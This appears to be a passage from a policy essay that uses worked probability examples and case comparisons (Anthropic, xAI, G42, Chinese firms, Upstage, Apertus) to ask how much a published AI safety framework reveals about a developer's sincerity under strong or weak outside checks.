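The size of the effect depends on how many developers are sincere and how many of the insincere ones publish frameworks. In an example with invented numbers, a country with strong outside checks and a country with weak ones each have 100 developers. In each country, 40 are sincere, meaning that they intend to follow their frameworks and do so, and all 40 publish.

The insincere developers differ in how much they would gain from publishing a framework, so some publish even where checks are strong. Suppose 30 per cent of them publish under strong checks and 90 per cent under weak ones. Suppose also that every insincere publisher breaks its framework in the first year, and that outsiders discover 50 per cent of the breaches under strong checks and 5 per cent under weak ones.

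| | Strong checks | Weak checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere publishers | 40 | 40 |
| Insincere publishers | 30% of 60 = 18 | 90% of 60 = 54 |
| Chance that a publisher is sincere | 40 ÷ 58 = 69% | 40 ÷ 94 = 43% |
| Insincere publishers not caught after a year | 9 | 51.3 |
| Chance that a publisher with no reported breach is sincere | 40 ÷ 49 = 82% | 40 ÷ 91.3 = 44% |

Before a developer publishes a safety framework, an observer in either country would estimate a 40 per cent chance that the developer is sincere. Under strong checks, publication raises this estimate to 69 per cent, and a quiet year then raises it to 82 per cent. Under weak checks, the two together raise it only to 44 per cent.

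The same calculation works for any number of years if the chance of detection stays the same each year:

chance of sincerity = s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × p × (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>]

Here, s is the share of developers that are sincere, p is the share of insincere developers that publish, d is the yearly chance of detection, and n is the number of quiet years. With weak checks, a developer would need more than 21 quiet years to reach the 69 per cent that a developer under strong checks has on the day it publishes.

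The example measures how much an observer learns from a framework, not how much the observer should trust the developer. If 70 per cent of developers under weak checks were sincere, one that published a framework would have a 72 per cent chance of being sincere, slightly higher than for a publisher under strong checks in the example. But nearly all of that confidence would come from what the observer already believed about the developers rather than from the framework.

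The most doubtful number is the 90 per cent of insincere Gulf developers assumed to publish. If an empty promise is so attractive there, it is odd that TII, MBZUAI and Humain haven't published one. Four developers are too few to estimate a rate, but perhaps a framework brings a Gulf developer little business. If only 30 per cent of insincere developers publish in either country, publication raises the chance of sincerity to 69 per cent in both. After a quiet year, that chance rises to 82 per cent under strong checks but only to 70 per cent under weak ones (40 ÷ 57.1). So the claim that publication means less in the Gulf depends on a guess about motives, but a quiet year means less there as long as outsiders are less likely to discover a breach.

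Where the law makes every large developer publish, insincere developers publish too, so publishing is no evidence of sincerity and the chance that a developer is sincere stays at 40 per cent. With 50 per cent detection, a year with no detected breach then raises that chance to 57 per cent (40 ÷ 70). This is roughly the position of a large developer under SB 53. Its framework matters because someone might notice a breach and the law can punish it, and no longer because the company chose to write the framework.

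At the other extreme, outsiders could check so thoroughly that they wouldn't need to guess whether a developer was sincere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "treaty-grade verification" for checks that people can rely on even if the company takes every opportunity to deceive them. If outsiders caught 95 per cent of breaches, a year in which they found none would raise the chance of sincerity from 43 to 94 per cent, even with all 54 insincere publishers included. No developer is close to allowing this. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied even contains a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

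### How good is detection in the West?

A 50 per cent chance of detection may be too high an estimate even for American companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined eight promises that sixteen companies made to the American government. None of the promises defined satisfactory conduct, such as how much red-teaming a company should do, so outsiders can't tell when a company has breached one. Only the promise on public reporting gave the public any means of checking what the companies had done.

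Capability thresholds are also hard to check, even for the developer. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had approached its thresholds and that it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. The models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If Anthropic's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a reporter or watchdog has little chance of doing so.

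Anthropic wrote this while explaining why it was loosening its policy, so it had a reason to stress the uncertainty. But it also said it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which was the more expensive choice.

### Detection is not sanction

In the same announcement, Anthropic retreated from a promise it had made publicly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

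Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review the report with access to nearly all of it. None of its models required such a review at the time.

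Anthropic now promises less but discloses more. Outsiders may predict its conduct better from regular risk reports than from a pledge to pause that it might have abandoned under pressure. But the pledge was at least supposed to stop a release, which a report can't do.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. One expert who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept first place in the institute's ranking and listed its shares nine months after its retreat.

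An insincere company in California can publish a strong safety framework, take credit for it, and openly remove the difficult parts before they become burdensome, instead of secretly breaking it. This is a serious problem for the claim that outside checks raise the penalty for insincerity.

xAI's record looks similar from outside, whatever its reasons were. It included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework followed in August without them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had also replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give some outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Anyone could compare the documents, but no authority is known to have penalised xAI for the changes.

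Public retreats can have consequences later, because legislators can see them too. *Trust but Verify*, a report that Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and has government bodies check the companies' claims. Eight days later, California's government proposed to trust companies less. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under this proposal, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

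These are recommendations, not laws, and they come from an elected politician who used the announcement to attack President Trump. Newsom also vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53, as Pho recounts. Still, officials in a state with unusually strong outside checks have decided that frameworks written by companies aren't enough. That makes it hard to argue that G42's framework would be adequate if G42 faced the same checks as OpenAI.

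### A ruler may have more to lose

Gulf developers may face penalties at least as large as those American developers face. California can fine OpenAI at most $1 million for one breach of its safety framework. If the American government stopped G42 from buying chips, G42 could lose the business it is building its largest campus for.

In the earlier example, an insincere developer stood to gain $10 million from publishing a framework. Suppose that losing access to chips would cost G42, in Abu Dhabi, $1 billion. Even with a 5 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss would be $50 million, so it would do better not to publish a promise it meant to break. A California company that faced only the $1 million fine would have an expected loss of $500,000 at a 50 per cent chance of detection, so it would publish such a promise. On these numbers, G42's framework would be the better guide to how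 the company that published it will behave.

The calculation works only if American officials would cut off the chips because of a safety breach. They have asked G42 about Chinese equipment and customers, but no publicly known rule makes its chip purchases depend on how it tests models. Officials might well react strongly if a G42 model helped someone make a biological weapon, but they are much less likely to react to a skipped test that harmed nobody.

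A large penalty can also encourage secrecy, because a ruler who fears exposure can hide the company's broken promises instead of making it keep them. An employer who tries to silence an evaluator risks a lawsuit in California but can use criminal law to do so in Abu Dhabi. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, so a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion may deter a developer less than the expected loss of $50 million suggests.

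### Can a framework work without an audience?

A framework can also be useful inside a company, even if nobody outside reads it. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and it had the stricter safeguards running by May 2025. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but outsiders can test the filters by trying to get around them.

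Safety frameworks may currently be better suited to guiding a company's own staff than to external accountability. Stelling and colleagues note that vague wording and unfinished plans make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its promises, but leave its staff free to improve their methods as they learn. G42 could benefit in the same way. Its register of models and two-stage tests could help a cautious manager catch a problem even if no journalist asked about it.

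A sincere developer in a country without a free press still needs to tell its engineers which tests to run and when to stop, which is the best reply to anyone who dismisses G42's framework as publicity. However, internal rules depend on someone being willing to enforce them. Like G42's hotline, the framework may work well for problems that the company's leaders want to fix and badly for problems they would rather ignore.

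### Promises that have not come due

The example assumed that every insincere developer breaks its framework in the first year. That is unrealistic for the Gulf, because a developer can't ignore a threshold that its models haven't reached. G42's models have probably been too weak to test its most important promises.

Suppose an insincere publisher has only a 10 per cent chance each year of building a model that reaches a threshold, and breaks its framework only then. With the original publishing rates, a year with no reported breach would raise the chance of sincerity from 69 to 70 per cent under strong checks and leave it at 43 per cent under weak ones. So G42's clean record on dangerous models would be very little evidence of sincerity even if G42 were based in California. The record doesn't count against G42 either, since a sincere developer with weak models would have the same one.

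A company without frontier models can still break promises that don't depend on a threshold. For example, G42 has promised yearly external reviews and transparency reports, and whether it delivers them is some evidence of how seriously it takes its other promises. But this evidence is limited, because a review costs far less than cancelling a model that was expensive to train.

### Autocracy, state ownership or something else?

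Checks on Gulf developers are weak, probably because the same people control both the developer and its regulator, and outsiders can't safely investigate either. Other countries have one of these problems without the other. Autocracy and state ownership both seem too simple as explanations.

| Developer | Who controls it | Can people at home safely investigate it? | Can the state act against its owners? |
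|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain | Members of the ruling families | No | Only if the rulers agree |
| Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek (China) | Private owners | Only within limits the state sets | Yes |
| xAI (United States) and Mistral (France) | Private owners | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public universities | Yes | The state is the owner, but courts, parliament and auditors can act |

China is also an autocracy, but its government doesn't run Alibaba or DeepSeek the way Abu Dhabi's ruling family runs G42. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. China also has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that these rules and the country's voluntary technical standards give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western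 ones in some areas.

None of the three Chinese companies in the institute's July 2026 index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a safety framework. The institute thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and its reviewers described relying entirely on the government for protection from extreme risks as "complete passivity". G42 is in almost the opposite position, because it has published a framework but has no legal duty to follow it comparable to the duties Chinese companies have.

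A Chinese regulator could detect and punish a breach without telling the public. Such enforcement would still make people safer if the regulator were competent and cared about biological weapons as much as it cares about political content. But foreign customers and governments would have to trust the Chinese state, just as they have to trust G42's owners.

China also shows that damaging accusations can come out of an autocracy. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a statistical comparison suggesting that Huawei had based one of its Pangu models on a model by Alibaba. Huawei denied the claim, and other researchers questioned the method. Within days, someone who claimed to work on Pangu posted an account on GitHub, an American website for sharing code, alleging that colleagues had passed off rivals' models as their own.

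The writer's identity and main claims remain unconfirmed. The claims were about originality, not safety, and Huawei is a private company, though it has close ties to the state. Even so, an engineer at G42 could try the same thing. The first accusation was possible because Huawei had released the model's weights, and the second because the writer could post anonymously on a foreign website. But readers were left with an accusation and a denial, because no independent body investigated and published its findings.

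South Korea handled a similar accusation differently. In January 2026 the head of a rival company accused the start-up Upstage of building its model on one from China's Zhipu. Upstage was taking part in a government programme that supports Korean companies in training models from scratch. Within days Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Later that month the government dropped Naver's cloud business from the same programme, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba. So state backing didn't prevent a public accusation, a quick test of the evidence or a penalty for a large national company.

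A company based in a democracy can still lack a meaningful safety framework, as xAI and Mistral show. The Future of Life Institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI has no procedure linking a breach to the decision to release a model. Mistral promised a framework at Seoul but didn't publish one, and it came last in the July 2026 index. Judged only on what each company has published, G42 has done better than Mistral.

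Yet outsiders can do more about xAI and Mistral. French journalists can ask Mistral about its missing framework without risking prison, and California's attorney general has already investigated xAI. The American government can also act quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The UAE government would have to overrule its own national security adviser to suspend a G42 model.

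Switzerland is the best test of whether state ownership is the problem. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a family of open language models called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and detailed information about the data, so outsiders can check far more about Apertus than about most commercial models. The federal audit office can examine both institutes, members of parliament can ask questions about them, and citizens can request documents under a freedom of information law. State ownership has given the public more ways to check Apertus than the public has to check a private company such as Mistral.

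TII is also a public laboratory that releases open models, so the comparison is fairly close. The main difference is that the Swiss government doesn't control the courts or the newspapers that might criticise it. But neither Apertus nor Falcon is a frontier model. Training the largest version of Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Swiss government hasn't yet had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and falling behind other countries. It could probably also keep the test results for a military model as secret as Abu Dhabi can.
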